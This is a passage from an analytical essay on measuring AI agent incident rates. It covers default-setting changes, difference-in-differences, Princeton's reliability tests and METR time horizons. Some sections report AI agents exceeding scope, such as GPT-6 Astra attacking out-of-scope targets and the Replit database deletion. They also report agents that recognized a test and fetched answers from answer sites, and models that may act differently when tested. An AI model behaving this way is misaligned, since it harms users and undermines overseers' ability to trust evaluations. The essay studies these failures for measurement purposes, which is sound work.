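The simplest way to fill an empty cell is to keep the older model available in the new product. If some users run the older model autonomously, the company can observe the 40 and compare it with the newer model's 25. This comparison assumes that people who stay with the older model do similar work to those who switch, but some may stay because the older model already handles their tasks well. Assigning the models at random would remove that problem.

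Researchers can also compare the same model inside and outside a product. In spring 2026, Claude Code users complained for six weeks that its quality had dropped. Anthropic traced the complaints to three changes in the product, including a lower default level of reasoning and an instruction to be less wordy. According to InfoQ's *Anthropic Traces Six Weeks of Claude Code Quality Complaints* (2026), the changes did not affect the models or the API that outside developers use. The instruction to be less wordy hurt coding quality in Sonnet 4.6, Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7.

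The complaints were about quality rather than harm, and none of the three changes altered permissions. But each change reached a different group of users at a different time, so together they looked like a broad decline. Anthropic's tests did not reproduce the problems at first. An outsider who had only the complaints and the model names could easily have blamed the models.

This also limits the approach of looking at the weeks between model releases. If people grant an agent more autonomy while its model stays the same, a change in the incident rate can't come from a new model. The smooth growth in Claude Code's longest turns suggests that such periods exist. But the analyst would have to know about every other change to the product in those weeks, and users learn of some only later, if at all.

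### Changes of default and difference-in-differences

A change of default settings is useful because it moves many people to a new mode on a known date, whatever they are working on. It is even more useful if it reaches some users before others, as Anthropic's August change did. Auto mode became the default for Pro, Max and Team plans first, while Enterprise customers and people using Claude Code through the API still had to choose it.

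Suppose two groups of customers both get the newer model at the same time, but only one of them loses the approval gate. Using the rates from the two-by-two table:

| Incidents per 10,000 tasks (invented) | Before | After | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Group that keeps the gate | 10 | 6 | −4 |
| Group that loses the gate | 10 | 25 | +15 |

The change in the first group shows the effect of the newer model with a gate. Subtracting it from the change in the second group gives +19, the effect of removing the gate. This method, called difference-in-differences, assumes parallel trends, meaning that the second group's rate would also have fallen by 4 if the default had not changed. If the second group had also started giving its agents riskier work, so that its rate would have fallen only to 8 with the gate, the real effect of removing the gate would be 17. Nobody can observe what would have happened,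 but an analyst can check whether the two groups' rates moved in parallel in the months before the change. The method also doesn't estimate the rate for the older model without a gate, so the 40 would still be missing.

In practice some people would switch back to manual approval, and they would probably be the more careful ones. The analyst should therefore keep them in the group that received the new default and divide the result by the change in the autonomous share. If the default raised that share by only 50 percentage points and the group's incident rate rose by 9.5 more than the other group's, the effect per task that changed mode would be 9.5 / 0.5, or 19 again. This works only if the new default affects incidents solely by changing the mode.

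Anthropic announced the change a week before it took effect, so its announcement has no such comparison. It instead compares sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged for review. A serious harmful action that the user hadn't explicitly asked for occurred in 6.3% of the flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode. If the safety systems flagged auto-mode sessions about 2.6 times as often as manual ones, the rates across all sessions would be equal. Users also chose their own mode, and may have kept manual approval for their riskiest work.

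Researchers have applied difference-in-differences to coding tools, though the studies here measure code output and quality, not incidents. One, by Suproteem Sarkar of the University of Chicago, used Cursor's decision to make its agent the default. *The productivity impact of coding agents* (Schulz, 2025), a summary written for Cursor, reports that organizations already using Cursor merged 39% more pull requests (proposed changes to a program) after the switch, compared with organizations that didn't use it. The share of merged changes later reversed did not change significantly, and the rate of bug fixes fell slightly.

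If the reversal rate stayed the same while merges rose 39%, the number of reversed changes also rose by about 39%. According to LeadDev, a publication for engineering managers, the estimate is based on 24 organizations using Cursor and eight that weren't. Reversals are uncommon, so a sample that small could easily miss a moderate change in their rate. A more serious problem is that organizations without Cursor got neither the new default nor any better models that Cursor added in the same months, so the 39% may include the effects of both. Comparing Cursor customers who got the new default with those who didn't would separate the two effects better.

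A study of open-source software has the same difficulty. *AI IDEs or Autonomous Agents?* (Agarwal, He and Vasilescu, 2026) followed 518 projects that adopted coding agents at different times and compared them with similar projects that had not. Warnings from an automated code checker rose by about 18%, and a measure of how hard the code is to follow rose by about 39%.

In 117 of the projects, developers had already used AI tools built into their code editors. These projects come closest to a change from advisory to acting mode, although the editor tools the researchers looked for could also run agents. Complexity rose by about 43% in this group, but it was already significantly higher two months before the first agent-written pull request, which adopting an agent can't explain. The researchers call such early differences concerning, but don't consider them a clear violation of parallel trends.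 The 19% rise in warnings in this group was not statistically significant.

A better design for measuring adoption doesn't necessarily separate the two causes. *Mining Architectural Quality Under Agentic AI Adoption* (2026), a study of Java projects, adjusts for anything that affects all projects in the same month. This adjustment would not remove the effect of a new model release, which affects only the projects that use the model. The comparison is useful for estimating what a team can expect if it adopts an agent with whatever model is current, but that is a different question from how much each cause contributes.

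Grouping projects by whether they adopted an agent can also hide differences in permissions. *A Few Pages of Markdown* (2026) points out that two projects may adopt the same agent but differ in whether they have written rules to constrain it. It also compares the results of Agarwal and colleagues with those of *Speed at the Cost of Quality*, an earlier study of projects that adopted Cursor, where warnings rose 30% and complexity 41%. The smaller rise in warnings that Agarwal and colleagues found, 18%, is not good evidence of progress, because the two studies cover different tools and projects, and neither recorded how much the developers let the tools do unsupervised.

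### When incidents change the mode

Companies also change permissions in response to failures. The software industry newsletter The Pragmatic Engineer reports that Amazon's retail division had a jump in outages caused by its own AI agents, and that junior engineers there now need a senior colleague to approve AI-assisted changes.

Comparing outages before and after such a rule would probably make it look more effective than it is. Suppose a team that normally has four outages a month has ten in one month and then adds a sign-off. If the next month has four again, outages have fallen by 60%, but they would have fallen just as much without the sign-off. Statisticians call this regression to the mean. Comparing the team with others that had an equally bad month but added no rule would help.

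Comparisons between teams have the opposite bias. If a company requires approval only where a mistake would be expensive, the teams that need approval will have more costly incidents than the autonomous teams, even if approval prevents most of them, and an analyst could wrongly conclude that approval is dangerous.

### Harder tasks in the same mode

Even when the deployment mode stays the same, people may give a better model harder work. The invented figures below are for a model with the same approval gate and equally careful reviewers in both periods.

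| Invented figures | Older model | Newer model |
|---|---|---|
| Errors on easy tasks | 0.5% | 0.25% |
| Errors on hard tasks | 4% | 2% |
| Share of tasks that are hard | 10% | 50% |
| Errors on all tasks | 0.85% | 1.125% |

The newer model makes half as many errors on each kind of task, but its overall failure rate is about a third higher. An analyst who split the data by mode would miss this improvement and conclude that the model had become less reliable.

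Anthropic thinks users may be attempting more ambitious tasks, and that this may partly explain why experienced users interrupt Claude Code more often. In Anthropic's sample of API traffic, people were less often involved in complex tasks than in simple ones. The company thinks this is partly because approving every step of a long job is impractical. But Claude Code asks for clarification more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest. Harder work can therefore raise the failure rate and lower the share of errors that people catch, while the agent's questions may prevent some errors.

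Grouping tasks by how long they would take a person, as well as by mode, would help, but analysts would have to classify the tasks the same way in both periods. If a newer model did the classifying, it might label a task easy that its predecessor had labeled hard. Some tasks have no earlier incident rate because nobody gave them to an agent until the newer model arrived. Someone would have to test the older model on those tasks.

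## What do tests of different models under the same conditions show?

The company that changed its model and removed its approval gate at the same time could observe only two of the four incident rates it needed. A test can provide some of the missing information, even for tasks that nobody gave the older model in real use. If the company runs both models on the same tasks, with the same tools and permissions, any difference in errors too large to be chance comes from the models.

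Testing different models under the same conditions measures their failure rate rather than their incident rate, because usually nobody reviews the output and nobody gets hurt. The failure rate is suitable for comparing the models' reliability because the incident rate also depends on reviewers, customers and journalists, who change from year to year.

Testing models under the same conditions is hard because an agent consists of both a model and a scaffold, the program that shows the model its tools, runs its tool calls and returns the results. A scaffold may suit one model better than another, so even a well-run test compares the models only within that scaffold.

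### The Princeton tests

The most detailed comparison comes from Princeton University, where Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, tested 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. The oldest, Claude 3 Haiku, came out in March 2024 and the newest, Gemini 3.5 Flash, in May 2026. (The first version of the paper, from February 2026, covered 14 models.)

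Rabanser and colleagues used two sets of tasks, GAIA and τ-bench. GAIA has 165 questions that require web browsing, file handling and several steps of reasoning. τ-bench simulates an airline's customer service, in which the agent talks to a simulated customer and changes bookings or issues refunds in a database. The agent succeeds only if the database ends up in the correct state. Other researchers had found errors in 24 of the 50 airline tasks, so the study used only the remaining 26. No employee confirms the agent's changes, so τ-bench tests something close to autonomous use.

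Each agent attempted every task five times. The researchers also reworded the instructions, made tools fail at random 20% of the time, and changed details such as field names and date formats. After each task the agent rated its own confidence from 0 to 100. GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model, checked the transcripts for broken rules, such as a refund of the wrong amount.

Their "reliability" is not the same thing as a low failure rate. Rabanser, Kapoor and Narayanan, in *New Paper*, a summary for general readers, explain that accuracy concerns the rate of failures and reliability concerns their nature. The share of tasks that an agent gets wrong is therefore the closest thing in the study to a failure rate, and the "reliability score" describes how the agent behaves across runs and conditions. It has four dimensions:

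| Dimension | How the score works | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Consistency | Average of three scores for how similar the outcomes, the actions and the costs are over repeated runs. For outcomes: (2 × success rate − 1)² | 5 of 5 successes gives 1, 4 of 5 gives 0.36, 3 of 5 gives 0.04 |
| Robustness | Accuracy under changed conditions divided by normal accuracy, with a maximum of 1, averaged over the three kinds of change | 72% after rewording and 80% before gives 0.90 |
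| Predictability | 1 minus the average of (confidence − outcome)², where success is 1 and failure is 0 | 90% confidence gives 0.99 after a success and 0.19 after a failure |
| Safety | 1 minus (share of tasks with a broken rule × mean severity), where severity is 0.25, 0.5 or 1 | Broken rules in 10% of tasks, with mean severity 0.5, gives 0.95 |

The overall reliability score is the average of the first three. Rabanser and colleagues keep safety separate because an average could hide a rare disaster. Like the harm formula, their safety score multiplies frequency by mean severity, but a language model assigns the severity and no money is lost.

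### How far the scores rose

Rabanser and colleagues found that accuracy climbed steadily over the 24 months of releases while the reliability score rose only a little. The score rose moderately on τ-bench and almost not at all on GAIA. Princeton's *AI Agent Reliability Tracker*, the project's website, reports that GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 were more accurate than their predecessors but no more reliable on GAIA.

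According to Fortune's *AI agents are getting more capable but reliability is lagging* (2026), which covers the February version of the paper, reliability improved half as fast as accuracy on the general benchmark and one-seventh as fast on the customer-service benchmark. The article seems to have swapped the two benchmarks, because the paper finds the weaker gains on the general one.

The τ-bench results explain the slow rise. The table compares three models, with data from Princeton's *Claude 3 Haiku on τ-bench (airline, clean)* and its companion pages *GPT-5.2 on τ-bench (airline, clean)* and *GPT-5.5 on τ-bench (airline, clean)*.

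| τ-bench, 26 airline tasks | Claude 3 Haiku (March 2024) | GPT-5.2 (December 2025) | GPT-5.5 (April 2026) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 20.5% | 60.3% | 79.5% |
| Reliability score | 0.70 | 0.81 | 0.89 |
| Consistency | 0.74 | 0.80 | 0.84 |
| Predictability | 0.38 | 0.69 | 0.84 |
| Robustness | 0.98 | 0.92 | 0.97 |
| Runs with a broken rule | 64% | 5% | 6% |

How far reliability lags behind accuracy here depends on the scale used. Claude 3 Haiku failed about four in five tasks but still had a reliability score of 0.70, so the score had little room to rise. From Claude 3 Haiku to GPT-5.5, the share of failed tasks fell by 74%, and the distance between the reliability score and a perfect 1 fell by a little over 60%. Measured by these relative reductions, reliability lags only modestly. The lag would still be large on GAIA, where the reliability score hardly moved.

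The score is also less separate from accuracy than Rabanser and colleagues intend. Predictability accounts for about five sixths of the score's rise from Claude 3 Haiku to GPT-5.5, and it improves automatically when an overconfident agent succeeds more often. An agent that always claimed 90% confidence would score 0.67 for predictability with GPT-5.2's accuracy and 0.83 with GPT-5.5's. Those are close to the two models' real scores, 0.69 and 0.84, so a rise of that size doesn't by itself show that GPT-5.5 judges its own work better. Princeton measures that separately by calculating how often an agent is more confident about a task it got right than about one it got wrong, where guessing would give about 0.5. GPT-5.2 scored 0.57 and GPT-5.5 scored 0.72, so GPT-5.5 was better at recognizing its own mistakes on these tasks.

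Outcome consistency has the opposite quirk, because an agent that always fails is perfectly consistent. The least accurate of the 15 models on the tracker's leaderboard, at 16.7%, has the fifth-highest outcome consistency. A model's outcome consistency can therefore fall when its accuracy improves from very low to mediocre.

The February version also miscalculated outcome consistency. It gave a task a score of zero unless all five runs had the same outcome, so four successes out of five counted as badly as three. Princeton corrected the formula after four readers noticed the mistake. Scores that had ranged from 0.30 to 0.75 now range from 0.55 to 0.87, though the correction may not explain the whole difference because the updated results also cover different models and a repaired scaffold. The agents now look less erratic, but the results still show reliability lagging behind accuracy.

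Under the same conditions, newer models made far fewer errors than older ones. They failed less often and broke fewer rules, which is the plainest result on whether models are failing more. GPT-5.5 broke rules slightly more often than GPT-5.2, but on 26 tasks the difference amounts to one or two runs.

The dimensions that have improved more slowly matter for the other part of the incident rate, the share of errors that nobody catches. Recent models are better calibrated, meaning that their average confidence is closer to their average success rate, but on GAIA they have not become noticeably better at telling their successes from their failures. An agent that gets 80 of 100 jobs right and reports 80% confidence in each is perfectly calibrated, yet a reviewer with time to check 20 jobs would find only about 4 of the 20 errors. If the agent had reported lower confidence in every job it got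 wrong than in any it got right, the reviewer could have found all 20 by checking the lowest-confidence jobs.

Rabanser and colleagues therefore want stricter requirements for agents that work without review. They think an agent that succeeds at 90% of tasks and fails unpredictably at the rest can be a useful assistant but not an acceptable autonomous system.

Rabanser and colleagues acknowledge in their summary that extending the February trend in a straight line would bring agents to 100% reliability in three years. They don't expect that, because they think going from 90% to 99% is about as hard as going from 99% to 99.9%. They also concede that reliability might stop mattering once accuracy is high enough, which they put at 99.9% to 99.999% for high-stakes autonomous work. They chose their metrics before running the experiments, which makes it somewhat less likely that hindsight shaped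 their pessimism. But they used only two sets of tasks, with one scaffold for each, which is thin evidence for a claim about agents in general.

### Tasks done half the time and tasks done dependably

METR, a research organization that tests AI models, has another way to compare what a model can do with what it does dependably. It gives models tasks, mostly in software, that take skilled people a known amount of time, and fits a curve of success rate against task length. A model's 50% and 80% time horizons are the task lengths at which it succeeds 50% and 80% of the time.

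In METR's estimates from late 2025, Claude Opus 4.5 had a 50% horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes, the longest METR had published, but an 80% horizon of only 27 minutes. OpenAI's GPT-5.1-Codex-Max had a 50% horizon of 2 hours 42 minutes and an 80% horizon of 32 minutes. The difference between 27 and 32 minutes is too small to be meaningful, given METR's wide margins of error. Someone who looked only at the 50% horizons would have expected Opus 4.5 to be clearly more dependable on half-hour tasks, but the 80% horizons show no such advantage.

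The 80% horizon is growing quickly too, doubling about every 4.2 months (roughly sevenfold a year) according to a May 2026 estimate by the UK's AI Security Institute. This is compatible with the flat GAIA scores because a time horizon is based on how often agents succeed, so it measures accuracy. Agents can fail less often at tasks of a given length while their remaining failures are as hard to predict as before.

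In May 2026, METR estimated the 50% horizon of an early version of Claude Mythos Preview at 16 hours or more, but it warns that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks. In March, it had corrected its method, which lowered recent models' values by up to 20%. The 50% horizon therefore can't show how much the newest models have improved. Even a model with a long 80% horizon fails about one in five tasks of that length, and the measure doesn't distinguish an unfinished program from a deleted database.

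### Where a newer model did worse

Newer models do not improve on every kind of failure. In simulations that the AI Security Institute reported in September 2026, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra acted against targets outside its assigned task in 29.2% of runs, compared with 6.3% for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. The institute tested Astra before its release, with OpenAI's filters for dangerous cyber activity switched off, so the result reflects the model more than the product customers use.

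Part of this 4.6-fold difference may come from differences in skill. The simulations counted the runs in which a model carried out the hostile action, and a less capable model that tried just as often would succeed less often. Whether skill or inclination changed hardly matters for predicting incidents, because a model that can now complete a harmful action is more dangerous even if its inclinations are unchanged. It does matter for choosing a remedy, since training a model to stay within its task will not help much if only its skill has changed.

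Later that month, the press reported that OpenAI had shelved the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra after internal tests of whether it kept to its authorized scope and behaved honestly. OpenAI had a strong commercial reason to release the model, so its decision not to makes the warning more credible than an ordinary test score. Withheld models can't cause incidents among customers, so the incident record covers only the models that developers considered good enough to release.

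The Princeton results include milder examples. Some of the most recent models were worse than earlier ones at telling their successes from their failures on GAIA. Smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones, possibly because larger models can approach a task in more ways.

Other behaviour improved over the same years. Rule-breaking on τ-bench fell from 64% of runs to about 6%, and Trout and colleagues cite benchmarks on which successive models became more helpful, more honest and less harmful. These findings are compatible with those from the AI Security Institute because they concern different failures. A model can become much better at charging the right fare and also more likely to go beyond its task when the opportunity arises.

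A model's failure rate is therefore an average over many kinds of failure, with weights that depend on what the model is allowed to do. A chatbot that only writes text can't attack an out-of-scope target, even if the model is prone to doing so. If a new model is better at answering questions but worse at staying within scope, it will cause fewer incidents in advisory mode and possibly more in autonomous mode. Its effect on the total then depends on the mix of modes. Kitagawa's averages divide this interaction equally between the reliability and deployment-mode effects.

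### Predicting incidents from a tested failure rate

Tests could help to explain the incident record if someone used them to predict it:

predicted incidents on record = tasks × tested failure rate × share of errors that nobody catches × share of incidents that reach the record

The invented figures below are for one kind of error by autonomous agents, such as deleting data that nobody asked them to delete.

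| Invented figures | Year 1 | Year 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Autonomous tasks | 500,000 | 3,000,000 |
| Failure rate in the test | 0.4% | 0.2% |
| Errors that nobody catches | 10% | 10% |
| Incidents that reach the record | 5% | 5% |
| Predicted incidents on record | 10 | 30 |
| Actual incidents on record | 10 | 60 |

The newer model failed half as often in the test, but people gave it six times as many tasks, so recorded incidents should have tripled. Instead, they rose sixfold. The unexplained doubling could mean that safeguards caught 80% of errors instead of 90%, that the share of incidents that were recorded doubled, or that the test missed something about the newer model.

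The prediction of a threefold rise depends on knowing how much the first two rows change. The next two can have any values as long as they stay constant. But with only ten incidents to start from, chance alone could put the expected number for year 2 anywhere between about 14 and 55, so 60 incidents would be fairly weak evidence that something else had changed.

This is indirect standardization with the expected rates taken from a test instead of an earlier year. Trout and colleagues recommend something similar for insurers, with test scores as an input for pricing, because records of past losses will always lag behind models that change this fast. They call such scores "quasi-actuarial data". Turning them into expected losses requires all the assumptions in the formula.

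### Why the prediction could fail

A failure rate measured in a test applies only to the mix of tasks in that test. Suppose an older model fails at 1% of simple tasks and 10% of complex ones, and a newer model fails at 2% and 4%. In a test with equal numbers of each, the newer model looks better, with a failure rate of 3% against 5.5%. If 90% of real tasks are simple, the newer model is worse, at 2.2% against 1.9%.

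An analyst can correct for this by reweighting the test to match real use, if the pattern of real use is known. Rabanser and colleagues explain that reliability engineers define reliability as the probability of working without failure for a given period under given conditions. That requires a clear definition of failure, a known distribution of demands and a fixed set of operating conditions. In their view, none of the three exists yet for AI agents, which may encounter any website, tool or instruction.

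These tests also leave out deliberate attacks, although attacks on agents are common in the incident records. A model that is twice as accurate with honest customers may be no better at ignoring a malicious instruction hidden in an email.

An agent that does something disastrous once in 50,000 tasks would have about a 0.3% chance of doing it in 130 runs, or five attempts at each of the 26 airline tasks. Even if none of the 130 runs ended in disaster, the true rate could be as high as about 2.3% at 95% confidence. Showing that the rate is below one in 50,000 would take about 150,000 runs without a disaster.

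Testers can get round this by creating conditions that make the rare failure likely, as the AI Security Institute's simulations did by giving models the opportunity to go out of scope. The result is a failure rate per opportunity. If such an opportunity came up once in a million real tasks, Astra's 29.2% would mean about 0.3 events per million tasks. Nobody publishes how often the opportunity comes up, so the 29.2% can't go into the formula on its own. The comparison between the two models is easier to apply to real use, provided customers give both similar work.

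Princeton also found faults in its own scaffold for GAIA. A missing component had made agents fail every task that involved an Excel spreadsheet, and the file containing each question and its answer was in a folder the agents could open. Accuracy on τ-bench also rose significantly for all the models when Rabanser and colleagues removed its faulty tasks. Changes in test conditions can distort a trend, so whoever repairs a test has to rerun the older models before comparing them with the new ones.

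Some folder names in the GAIA scaffold contained "GAIA", so an agent could recognize that it was taking a well-known test. In many cases, agents went straight to a website that hosted the answers. Princeton has since removed the name and blocked the common answer sites. A more capable model is probably better at finding such shortcuts, so part of the apparent progress in accuracy could have come from cheating.

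A model that recognizes a test may also behave differently even when there is no answer to look up. It could follow the rules more carefully than it would for a customer, making its tested failure rate too low. It could also treat a simulated target as fictional and attack it more readily than a real one, making the rate too high. The 2026 breaches by agents under test show that test targets are not always simulated.

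Rabanser and colleagues conclude that their metrics could have revealed, before release, the weaknesses behind several well-known incidents, including the Replit database deletion. They suggest, for example, rewording an instruction not to delete the database and checking whether the agent still obeys. This is a sensible test, but they proposed it after the deletion and did not run it on Replit's agent. It would be more convincing to publish the predicted number of incidents for a new model before its release, then compare it with the recorded number a year later.
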